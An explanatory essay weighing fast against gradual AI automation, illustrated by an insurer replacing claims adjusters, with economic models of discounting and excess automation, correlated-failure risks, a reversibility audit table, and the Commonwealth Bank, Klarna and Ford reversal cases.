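# Profit and Speed versus Stability and Reversibility in Deploying Automation

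## Speed, profit, stability and reversibility: what is being weighed

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. A firm can hand a department's work to a new system within one quarter, or it can move the work over several years while people stand by to take it back. The faster course usually earns more at the start, but it leaves less time to find out what the system does badly and fewer people to turn to if it does much of the work badly.

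### One claims department

Suppose an insurer wants to replace most of its claims department with an AI system. Adjusters now investigate each claim and decide what the insurer owes. The system would read the documents, compare them with the policy, and pay or refuse the claim.

The gains from automation come almost at once. Payroll falls once severance is paid, and customers with simple claims get an answer the same day. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that Allianz Partners, the travel insurance and assistance arm of the German insurer Allianz, reduced its claims processing from days to minutes, though people still make the decisions. The company also plans to cut hundreds of jobs as it adopts AI, as many as 1,800 according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026).

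The harms appear later. In the second or third year, the system meets a kind of claim it handles badly, such as damage to a new type of car battery, and refuses hundreds of people whose claims are valid. Most of them never appeal. By the fifth year, the insurer has few experienced adjusters because it stopped hiring beginners. This last harm is open to dispute. *Can AI turn a three-year claims adjuster into a 20-year veteran?* (Snape, 2026) reports that the claims chief of the insurer MSIG USA thinks technology could greatly speed up an adjuster's development, but also sees the bar for entry-level recruits rising. Faster training does little for an insurer that has stopped hiring beginners.

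Even the early gain is uncertain. *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* (Snape, 2026) cites research by the consultancy Gartner on organisations that had piloted or deployed "autonomous business capabilities". About 80% had reduced their workforce, but those with strong returns had cut jobs at almost the same rate as those with modest or negative returns. This comparison between firms can't establish causation, but it gives some reason to doubt that the job cuts themselves produce the returns.

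Companies can also automate work over several years instead of in one quarter. Ergo, owned by the reinsurer Munich Re, is spreading about 1,000 job cuts over five years to the end of 2030 and has ruled out forced redundancies in that time, according to Claims Journal's *Munich Re Unit to Cut 1,000 Positions as AI Takes Over Jobs* (2026). On that timetable, some of the people who know the old way of working are likely to still be there when the new one first goes wrong.

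### Stability, resilience and three kinds of reversal

*Stability* means that a system keeps working within acceptable limits in normal use and under ordinary disturbances, such as a Monday rush of claims. *Resilience* is the ability to keep essential functions going during a failure and to recover afterwards. A system can have one without the other. For example, a claims system may run smoothly for three years, then fail during a major storm when none of the remaining staff know how to send emergency payments by hand. A system's *fallback* is the people, tools and procedures that can do the work if the firm withdraws it.

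*Reversibility* is how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo a deployment and its effects. The word covers three rather different tasks.

Reversing the software is easier than reversing its effects. Engineers can often return a program or a model to an earlier version within an hour, which they call *rollback*, if they have kept that version in working order. But rollback may leave the effects in place. A widow whose claim the system refused in March will still be unpaid in April unless somebody reopens her file.

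Reversing the organisational changes takes longer. The insurer has to find adjusters, teach them its policies, restore the old procedures, and perhaps buy its way out of a contract with the AI vendor. Its former staff have found other jobs or retired. BCG's *How AI Agents Cut Costs for Health Insurers* estimates that many health insurers will lose 30% to 50% of their experienced workforce to retirement over the next decade. BCG is a consultancy making a case for AI agents, so the figure deserves some caution, but if it is roughly right, even insurers that automate nothing will have fewer experienced staff to fall back on.

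Changes across society are the hardest to reverse, and no single firm can reverse them. Suppose every large insurer has automated its claims. Repair shops now write their estimates for the software, young people have stopped training as adjusters, and no large insurer offers customers a human review. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic account of this problem in 1980. He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers cite this dilemma far more often than they use his remedies. Those remedies included keeping options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and preferring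 many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. For insurers, that would mean, for instance, not all buying the same claims model from the same vendor.

The one-click rollback that a vendor promises is useful but limited, because it restores last month's model but does not bring back the adjusters or their trade.

### Why profit favours speed

Each month of delay in deploying automation permanently forfeits a month of wage savings. If the claims system would save $2 million a month, a six-month trial costs $12 million. The finance director can calculate that cost, but nobody can calculate the cost of the fault that the trial would have caught. Hill (2025) reports that the insurer Chubb expects its automation programme to cut its combined ratio (claims and expenses as a share of premiums) by about 1.5 points. That would save about $15 million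 a year for every $1 billion of premiums.

Being early can also bring customers and data. An insurer that pays in minutes attracts people who are tired of waiting weeks elsewhere. With more customers, it also collects more claims corrected by humans, which it can use to improve the next version of its model. But this lead may not last. Raghuram Rajan, the University of Chicago economist and former governor of India's central bank, doubts in a 2026 column in Mint that the first AI laboratory to build a self-improving model would stay ahead for good. He expects a lead of a month or two before rivals follow or leapfrog it, and notes that the leading position already changes hands regularly. An insurer with years of private claims records may keep its lead longer than a laboratory, whose rivals can hire its staff.

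Investors add to the pressure for speed. Shareholders pay for expected growth, and analysts question managers of listed companies every quarter. In its December 2025 investor presentation, Chubb set out a plan to cut headcount by about 20% over three to four years, with about 85% of its major underwriting and claims processes automated. After an announcement like that, a manager who wants another year of testing is asking to miss a public target. The pressure need not lead to abrupt layoffs. Recamara reports in *Chubb CEO signals significant workforce reductions as AI strategy accelerates* that Chubb expects most of the reduction to come from ordinary staff turnover.

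The last commercial reason is the cost of computing, which weighs most on the companies that build the models. They pay for chips and data centres before they have customers, and the bill is the same whether the machines are busy or idle, so low use raises the cost of each unit of work. Lenders still expect interest and the chips lose value as better ones appear, so past spending affects the companies' decisions even though in strict logic it should not. Rajan argues that this spending pushes the laboratories to show revenue quickly, and so to press their systems on ordinary businesses. He says those businesses can replace staff, which brings in revenue faster, or redesign the work and retrain people, which takes more time and thought but in his view preserves jobs and stability.

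### The case for going fast

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. A family waiting three weeks for the money to replace a wrecked car is worse off for every day that a sound system stays in testing. Software can also catch mistakes that people make. According to PYMNTS, a claims tool at the reinsurer Swiss Re raised more than 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year and identified hundreds of chances to recover money that human adjusters had missed. These counts don't measure how many of the alerts and opportunities proved correct, but a cautious firm that ignores them is overlooking a possible benefit of automation.

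People also learn things from using a system that they can't learn from testing it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, holds that the effects of technology in general become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. An insurer can run its system on ten years of old claims and still not learn how customers will word their claims once they know that a machine reads them. The need to learn this from live claims is a strong argument for starting somewhere, but a much weaker one for starting everywhere at once, since a fault that shows up in one region's travel claims would show up there even if the other regions kept their adjusters.

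A careful firm may also lose business. If its slower, more expensive service drives customers to a rival that tested less, the public ends up with the rival's system and the caution has achieved nothing. People in the industry already talk this way; Insurance Times describes a trade that must adopt AI or be left behind. Such warnings often come from people with something to sell, but the mechanism is sound. Rajan expects it in banking, where a few banks with far better chatbots would put pressure on the rest.

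Sometimes there is little to trade off. When an outage stops the insurer's customers from claiming, they complain that day and leave at renewal, so the firm has a strong commercial reason to pay for spare capacity and a trained fallback. Profit and stability favor the same decisions when a failure is quick, easy to trace, and costly to the firm that caused it. They diverge when a person is wrongly refused and never learns of it. They also diverge for rare disasters, because a well-staffed fallback looks like waste in every year without one. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a commentary from the British actuaries' professional body, notes that protection against major shocks is often worth most when the shock comes, and that conventional measures of return may miss its value. Where the harm doesn't affect the firm, outsiders have to look for it. That work is at an early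 stage, and regulators in 12 American states are still piloting a tool for assessing how insurers use AI.

### What a later loss is worth today

Suppose the fast rollout will cost the insurer $100 million in 20 years' time. How much should that weigh against savings this year? The standard answer is *discounting*, which converts a future sum into its *present value*:

present value = future amount ÷ (1 + r)^t

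Here *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* the number of years. At 10%, a $100 million loss in 20 years is worth about $15 million today, because $15 million invested at that rate grows to roughly $100 million over the period. At 2%, the loss is worth about $67 million today. A rollout that brings in $30 million now is therefore worthwhile at 10% but not at 2%, even though the system, the customers and the loss are the same in both calculations.

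Ten per cent is an ordinary rate for a company. Firms compare a project's expected return with a minimum they set themselves, the *hurdle rate*. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, collected these rates from companies' calls with analysts and found that they averaged 3 percentage points above the firms' cost of capital, the return investors require. Most firms changed the rate less than once in five years. By contrast, most organisations in a survey described in AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026) start from the cost of capital itself, while others add a buffer. A firm with a 10% cost of capital and the average 3-point margin would discount the $100 million loss to under $9 million.

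A high hurdle rate favours projects that bring savings early and problems late, as in the claims department. It holds back any project that pays off slowly, including automation, and Gormsen and Huber use this to explain why American firms have invested less than theory predicts.

The 2%, by contrast, comes from economists who advise governments. More than three-quarters of the experts surveyed in *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) found 2% acceptable as a risk-free rate for society. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, arrived at the same rate for the British Treasury. They start with 0.5% for impatience. To this they add the expected growth in consumption per head, 1.5% a year, multiplied by 1.25 because an extra pound means less to richer people. They then subtract 0.5% for the possibility of rare economic disasters, which makes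 saving more valuable. The total is 1.875%, and after considering bond yields and other evidence they settle on 2%.

Governments do not all use that figure. Freeman and Groom add 1% for risk on ordinary public projects, and the British government has since lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). The Treasury announced the change on 4 September, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). In the United States, guidance for regulators changed from rates of 3% and 7% to 2%, according to the White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024), but the next administration withdrew the change in January 2025. The insurer's loss is worth about $55 million today at 3% and about $26 million at 7%.

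Inflation explains part of the gap between the company and the economist, because companies' discount rates usually include it and governments' usually don't. With inflation at 2%, a 10% hurdle rate is about 8% in real terms, and a loss of $100 million at today's prices would be valued at about $22 million, still a third of the economist's figure. Risk accounts for some of the remaining gap. Adding a risk premium to the discount rate makes sense for profits that may not appear, but companies can easily make the mistake of applying it to losses that are most likely in a crisis. The higher rate makes those losses look smaller when they should look larger. Freeman and Groom instead use a lower rate for projects that protect society against disasters, such as preparations for a pandemic, and discount their benefits at only 1.5%.

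An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Discounting reduces the weight of a future cost, but a decision-maker can leave an externality out entirely. If $80 million of the $100 million falls on refused claimants and the public, the insurer counts only its own $20 million, which is worth about $3 million today at a 10% discount rate and $13 million at 2%. It leaves out the other $80 million whatever rate it uses.

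### The order of the decision

The decision about pace therefore starts with who bears the costs. The next consideration is what the firm could undo in its software, its organisation and the world around it. The record of companies that reversed their job cuts is some guide to this.

Waiting can have *option value*, the extra worth of a choice that lets people act on what they learn later. How much it has depends on how they learn. *Learning by doing* means finding out about a technology by using more of it, and *learning by waiting* means finding out about it over time while its use stays at the present scale.

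Harm to society as a whole and the chance of catastrophe each need separate treatment. Economists describe the chance of catastrophe with a *hazard rate*, the probability per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The extreme case is *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Some researchers suggest that *frontier models*, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time, could cause such a catastrophe. That possibility is also the main reason people give for *pacing*, or slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

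A firm can plan a *staged release*, in which it deploys to a small share of users or tasks first and expands only when the system meets set conditions. The plan could still fail because rivals may not slow down, or because the firm may find that it can't afford to stop when a condition isn't met.

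## Counting the costs that the deploying firm does not bear

The insurer's business case for its claims system includes only what the insurer itself will pay or save on wages, software, severance and perhaps a few lawsuits. To find the externalities, someone has to trace the system's effects outside the firm. The dismissed adjusters spend less, so other businesses lose sales, and some adjusters can't pay their bills while they look for work. If other insurers have bought the same system, a fault can also stop claims processing across the industry on the same day.

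### Lost customers

People who lose their jobs cut their spending, and some of that spending was revenue for the firm that dismissed them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this effect with N identical firms that share their industry's revenue equally. Each firm chooses what fraction *a* of its jobs to automate.

For every job it automates, a firm saves *s*, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI. The industry as a whole loses ℓ in sales:

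ℓ = share of income that workers spend in the industry × share of lost income that they don't recover × wage

Firms automate the easy jobs first, so fitting AI into each further job costs more. In the model, this integration cost is *k* × *a*.

Because the firms share revenue equally, a firm that automates one more job loses only ℓ/N in sales, and its rivals lose the rest. It stops when its saving no longer exceeds the costs it bears itself:

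s = ℓ/N + k × a, so a = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together to make their combined profit as large as possible, they would count all of ℓ:

s = ℓ + k × a, so a = (s − ℓ)/k

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the excess automation:

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

A monopolist has no gap, because all the lost sales are its own. The gap grows with the number of firms, so in this model competition makes the problem worse.

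In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. Take a job that pays $100,000. The AI costs $30,000, so the firm saves $70,000. The worker recovers $30,000 of the lost pay and would have spent half of the other $70,000 in the industry, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales. Suppose also that integrating the next job costs $1,000 more for each percentage point of jobs already automated.

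With five firms, each bears $7,000 of the lost sales. Each firm therefore keeps automating until the next job would cost $63,000 to integrate, which happens at 63% of its jobs. If the five decided together, they would stop at 35%. They automate 1.8 times as much as is best for them as a group, and this ratio approaches 2 as the number of firms grows.

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Each firm's profit gain per original job | Workers' income compared with before |
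|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6,125 | 76% |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4,594 | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | $2,205 | 56% |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | 51% |

In the bottom row, the firms replace 70% of their staff and end up with the profits they started with.

A manager who understands all this still has no commercial reason to stop. If one of the five firms holds at 35% while the others go to 63%, it ends up $1,715 per job worse off than before anyone automated, whereas joining in would have left it $2,205 better off. Its restraint mostly benefits its rivals, who gain $1,960 per job each. For each firm, 63% is the most profitable choice whatever the others do, which makes it a *dominant strategy* in game theory. Better AI doesn't solve the problem. If the AI also produces more than the person it replaces, each firm automates further in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, but no firm gains customers when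 they all do it.

### Why most remedies fail in the model

A universal basic income raises every firm's sales by an amount that doesn't depend on how much the firm automates, so it doesn't change the most profitable level of automation. A tax on profits doesn't change that level either, because it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation. Both may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as keeping displaced workers out of poverty.

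Retraining and profit sharing would also narrow the gap between how much the five firms automate and what would be best for them jointly. If retraining let displaced workers recover 65% of their lost pay instead of 30%, the gap would fall from 28 percentage points to 14. Sharing profits with workers helps because they spend some of the money in the industry, but even if the five firms gave workers all their profits, they would still automate 58% of jobs. The firms also would not share profits voluntarily, because each dollar a firm gives away brings back only ten cents in sales.

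An agreement between the firms would have to include all of them. If four of the five acted as one, they would still automate 42%, and each would gain by breaking the agreement.

A tax on each automated job works because it raises the cost of automating the next one. The right rate here is $28,000, the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. The tax cuts the firm's saving per job to $42,000, and after subtracting its own $7,000 in lost sales, the firm stops automating at 35%. The government could return the revenue to the firms or spend it on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. The tax office would have to work out which jobs a firm had automated, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

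### How far to trust the result

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half their income in their own industry. Insurance adjusters don't spend half their pay on insurance. If they spent a twentieth, five insurers would automate about 69% of jobs, compared with the 66.5% that would be best for them jointly, and the gap would nearly vanish. Grocers, landlords and others outside insurance would lose the rest of the spending, which is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model of one industry understates the problem.

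They have a point, but a model of the whole economy also has to include what owners and AI suppliers do with their gains. In the basic version, owners spend nothing in the industry. If they spent half their profits there, the five firms would behave like three and automate 58%. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) illustrates how much this matters with two scenarios. In the adverse one, automation lowers the income of low-skilled workers, and both consumption and capital fall. In the one led by productivity gains, consumption, capital and output all rise.

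The basic version also holds wages fixed. If displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and wages fall, firms have less to gain from automating. At a wage of $80,000, the same formulas give 44% for five firms and 22% for the level that would be best for them jointly. The gap is smaller but remains. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) instead assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work. In that model, tasks move to machines but the number of people employed doesn't fall.

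Real firms also differ in size. A firm with half the market bears roughly half of the lost sales, so it has more reason for restraint than a small one. Firms that compete year after year might punish a rival for automating too fast, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt they would, because a firm's level of automation is hard for rivals to see and hard to reverse.

New kinds of work could reverse the result. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, they would spend more. Each firm would ignore most of the benefit to its rivals and so automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely in the near term, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

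I find one feature of the accounting more troubling than any of these.

The firms in the model always sell their whole output, and weaker demand lowers the price. Customers who keep their incomes then pay less for the same goods. The model's measures of loss count only profits and wages, so they leave this benefit out.

### The employment evidence

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas open with examples of layoffs. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Salesforce, which sells business software, replaced 4,000 customer-support staff with AI agents. These announcements are weak evidence for the model because they give the employer's explanation for a cut and don't show whether the workers found other jobs.

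Broader data suggest a narrower effect so far. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 paper by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen for early signs that AI is affecting entry-level workers most. The title of the three economists' August 2026 update begins "No Widespread Displacement", but the update estimates that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers.

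Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement hasn't reached the scale their mechanism requires, and describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. Profits falling across an industry during mass layoffs would support their argument, since cheaper production would normally raise profits. They suggest looking for this pattern in customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms. Until such evidence appears, an insurer has little basis for assigning a large cost to lost demand, but it shouldn't assume that its revenue will hold steady if every employer makes the same cuts.

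### Workers who cannot borrow

A dismissed adjuster may be earning a decent living again in four years but be unable to pay her rent this winter. Borrowing against her future pay would let her spread the loss over many years, but banks rarely lend to unemployed people on that basis. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues for slower automation because of this problem.

A firm that discounts at a market interest rate of 5% treats $1,000 today as equal to $1,050 next year. An adjuster who has run out of credit might give up $1,500 next year to get $1,000 now. Slower automation would keep her wages up when she most needs them but reduce output somewhat later. She can't make that trade with the firm, so it automates as if she could borrow at 5% too.

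Beraja and Zorzi show that this makes automation too fast even for a government that doesn't care about inequality. In their basic model, a tax on automation combined with measures that affect how workers move between jobs can help displaced workers without leaving anyone else worse off. The problem would exist even without competition, because a monopolist would bear all of its lost sales but still have no reason to count its former employees' difficulty paying rent.

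To estimate how much slower automation should be, they fitted a richer model to the American economy, including unemployment benefits, income taxes and the wages of different occupations since 1980. Without intervention, half of the eventual automation takes place within 16 years. The best policy in the model lengthens this half-life to 22 years. If the half-life stayed constant, the change would be about 27% complete after ten years instead of 35%. The tax on automation investment that achieves this starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. By then most workers who are going to move have done so, and the government has no further reason to slow automation.

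The estimated overall welfare gain from slowing automation is modest, at 0.20%. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put the overall gain at 4%, twenty times as much. Slowing automation raises welfare in both versions, but the estimate changed so much that the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The model also covers wage changes over several decades, and AI could displace people much faster.

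Beraja and Zorzi also estimate that a government paying workers directly would have to give the average worker whose job is automated about $20,000, in present value, to help them as much as the tax does. For an insurer that dismisses 500 adjusters, those payments would total $10 million, which the claims system saves in five months at $2 million a month. The workers' full losses are larger, because the tax makes up for only part of them.

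An insurer can reduce this cost, unlike lost demand, without waiting for its rivals. It can give long notice, pay people while they retrain, or spread the cuts over several years, as Ergo plans to do. Each of these reduces the early savings, so they are easy to leave out of the business case.

### Failures that many firms share

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Many of the nearly 8,000 shares and funds traded that day moved in the same way. The staffs of the SEC, which regulates American share trading, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, published their joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

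In their account, prices were already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was meant to protect shares the company owned against a fall. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

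Selling a fixed share of volume is a precaution that relies on a busy market being able to absorb more sales, as it usually can. That afternoon, much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They bought contracts from the fund and other sellers, then sold them on, often to one another. These trades added to the volume without bringing in lasting buyers.

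Suppose traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute. The algorithm tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If the high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 200,000, the algorithm tries to sell 18,000, even though no more people want to own them. The price falls, and the algorithm keeps selling.

During the crash, the high-frequency traders traded much as they had on the three previous days. Testing any one of their trading programs alone, on data from an ordinary week, would probably not have revealed the danger, because it came from how the programs reacted to each other. Investors who sold at the bottom lost money, and nobody had counted those losses in the cost of their trading system. People still dispute the causes of the crash, and some explanations involve deliberate manipulation, but the feedback between selling and volume can occur without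 it.

Firms that depend on the same supplier can also fail together. Suppose ten insurers each use a different claims model, and each model has an independent 2% chance of a serious fault in a given year. The chance that all ten models fail in the same year is practically zero. If all ten insurers use one model with the same 2% chance of a fault, the chance that they all fail together is 2%. Each insurer's own risk is the same in both cases, so its business case looks the same.

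The difference is large for customers. When one insurer's system fails, its customers can switch, and it may be able to hire adjusters from elsewhere to clear the backlog. When every insurer's system fails, those adjusters are all busy or have left the trade. A shared model also repeats its mistakes across insurers, so a driver whom one insurer wrongly rejects may be rejected by all the others. The shared model may still be better built than anything the ten insurers could produce separately. If it cut the chance of a fault to 1% a year, the expected number of failures would halve, but there would still be a 1% chance each year that every insurer's system fails at once.

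The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, has studied this kind of dependence among financial firms that rely on a few AI suppliers. It identified weaknesses in criticality, concentration and substitutability. For the insurer, criticality is how much of its essential work depends on the vendor, concentration is how many other firms rely on the same vendor, and substitutability is how easily it could switch to another. The report also lists market correlations among AI-related vulnerabilities. Buying from different vendors wouldn't remove these correlations if the vendors' models all reacted to the same news in the same way.

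Regulators can't yet measure much of this. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that their monitoring is at an "early stage", and that limited data and a lack of transparency make market correlations and dependence on suppliers especially hard to track. An insurer therefore can't assume that its regulator knows how many competitors use the same model. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned G20 finance ministers about the risks of frontier models, especially to cyber security. He called on financial institutions to make sure that they can respond and recover, and that their critical suppliers are resilient (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

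Past failures of ordinary software give some idea of how large these costs can be. The July 2024 outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update led to about $5.4 billion in losses, according to a Canadian regulators' report described in Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. Neither that outage nor the Flash Crash involved a modern AI model, so they are better evidence about shared dependence in general than about how often AI systems will fail together.

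### A checklist for the business case

These costs overlap, so simply adding them up would count some of them twice. For example, an adjuster's lost wages include some of the money the adjuster would have spent at a shop, which is also part of the shop's lost sales. The list should also include benefits to outsiders, such as lower prices and faster payments.

- Lost demand: the forecast keeps revenue steady while assuming that competitors will make the same job cuts. A later sign is that profits fall across the industry even though everyone's costs have gone down.
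- Hardship among former staff: the plan stops at the severance payment, and nobody will check six months later who has found work or what it pays.
- Harm to customers who don't complain: the insurer measures wrong refusals only by counting appeals.
- Dependence on a common supplier: the fallback relies on a contractor or competitor that uses the same vendor, or the vendor won't disclose how many firms share its model.
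- Systems that react to each other: every test ran the new system alone on past data, with no attempt to simulate what happens when other firms' systems respond.

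## Checking what could be undone after deployment

Once an insurer has counted the costs of its claims system, it needs to know which it could undo. An auditor can find out by dividing the deployment into six layers and asking how long each would take to reverse, what reversal would cost, who can order it, and when somebody last rehearsed it. The table gives answers for an imaginary insurer and a suitable rehearsal for each layer.

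| Layer | Time to reverse | Main cost | Who can order it | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | An hour | Engineers' time | Engineer on duty | Run last month's version for a morning |
| Data and past decisions | Weeks to a year | Adjusters' time, back payments | Head of claims | Reopen and correct 200 old claims |
| Staff and skills | Months to years | Recruitment, training, higher pay | Chief executive | Process one day's claims without the system |
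| Contracts and computing | Until the contract ends | Exit fees, paying two suppliers | Finance director | Load a month's records into other software |
| Users' dependence | Months | Complaints, lost customers | Head of customer service | Withdraw the service from a small group |
| Copies outside the firm | Possibly never | No upper limit | Nobody | None |

The rehearsal matters because the other answers are guesses until somebody tests them. An organization may state in its continuity plan that staff can pay claims by hand within a day, even though the only person who knew how has retired.

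The insurer can reverse the deployment only as fast as it can restore the slowest layer it can't do without. If engineers can withdraw the model in an hour but hiring and training adjusters takes eight months, the insurer needs eight months to return to working as it did before. How much it should spend to shorten that time is a separate calculation, which depends on what it would learn from a pilot or a delay.

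### Software and past decisions

A rollback can fail for ordinary reasons. The new version may store claims in a format that the old one can't read. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor may have already retired the old version. The insurer also has to decide in advance who may order a rollback. Otherwise, an engineer who notices a surge of refused claims at three in the morning may not dare to stop the whole department's work on her own authority.

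Correcting past decisions takes people. Suppose the system decides 1,000 claims each working day, and the insurer notices a fault after 60 working days, leaving 60,000 decisions to check. At ten a day each, the insurer's original 500 adjusters could finish in 12 working days if they did nothing else. If it has kept only 25, they would need 240 working days, which is nearly a year. By then some claimants will have sold the damaged car or borrowed money at a high rate.

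The adjusters can do this only if the insurer recorded which version decided each claim and on what evidence. They also need to know how the decisions were used afterward. If engineers trained another model on the wrongful refusals, that model may repeat them long after the rollback.

### Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and Ford

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a staffing decision within weeks. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. An AI voice bot was to replace 45 of them on the customer inquiry line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, as IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* reports.

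The union's members disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports their accounts of rising call volumes, offers of overtime, and team leaders answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August, four days before the next hearing, the bank reversed the job cuts. A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. The workers could stay, move elsewhere in the bank, or leave with a payment.

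The bank's figure and the union's account could both be true. If the bot handles 2,000 calls a week while customers make 3,000 more, the staff have 1,000 extra calls to answer. The union says management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the increase would last for months. The insurer could make the same mistake by counting the claims its system settles without checking how many arrive.

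The bank offered the 45 workers the chance to continue in their current roles, which suggests that most or all of them had not yet left, although news reports often list the case among companies that had to rehire people. The bank didn't have to recruit or train anyone. The case is therefore good evidence for giving long notice, since the notice period left time to discover the error, but it provides little evidence of how hard it is to rebuild a department that has gone. It also shows the value of letting somebody outside management challenge the figures, because the bank's managers could have reversed the decision at any time but did so only after weeks of pressure from the union.

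Klarna, a Swedish payments company, only partly reversed its automation of customer service. It had promoted its chatbot as doing work comparable to that of hundreds of human agents. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that Klarna began recruiting people again in 2025, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged the company had gone too far in relying on the chatbot to cut costs. The chatbot still handles routine inquiries.

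A Klarna spokesperson later told Fortune that difficult and sensitive cases need human agents, according to ETV Bharat's *AI ਦਾ ਘੱਟ ਹੋ ਰਿਹਾ ਅਸਰ* (2026). The company had directly hired only a small number of highly skilled people, partly to learn where customers most value human contact. An insurer could copy this by keeping a few adjusters for hard claims. This would probably improve its service, but the insurer would still lack a fallback, because a few specialists couldn't take over all the routine work during an outage.

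Ford said in a statement to Fortune only that it had hired more than 350 experienced specialists to work alongside newer employees. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that some had worked for Ford before and others came from its suppliers. Ford (2026) gives the number as roughly 300 and doesn't mention any failure of AI. Many articles, however, describe these veteran engineers, known inside the company as "gray beards", as staff whom Ford dismissed for AI and then had to take back.

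Ford's executives were franker with reporters. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and feeding in its design requirements (SupplyChainBrain, *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*). He also said Ford hadn't preserved the knowledge of its experienced engineers before many of them left (Outlook Business, *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*).

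Ford took three years to hire these veterans. They now run mandatory weekly design reviews and have reprogrammed some of the AI tools, which Ford still uses. In the same period, the company replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, and overhauled its software testing. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2026 survey of new cars, which covers only the first three months of ownership. Nobody can say how much of that improvement came from the veterans. Better design reviews can't fix cars Ford has already sold, so it still expects more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs this year.

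### Why the rehiring surveys don't give a reversal rate

Three cases can't show how often firms reverse their cuts, and neither can the surveys that journalists quote for this purpose. The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed about 2,000 American hiring managers and describes its best-known result, 32%, in two ways. *Navigating the AI era* reports that 32% of those who had eliminated positions after adopting AI later added them back. *The AI hiring paradox* reports that 3 in 10 employers had eliminated positions and then restored them, which would be a share of all employers.

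These are very different claims. Suppose 400 of 1,000 managers have cut a role because of AI. On the narrower reading, 128 of them restored one. On the broader reading, 320 did, or 80% of those who made cuts. News reports are split too. Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* repeats the broader version from CNBC, while Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) uses the narrower one.

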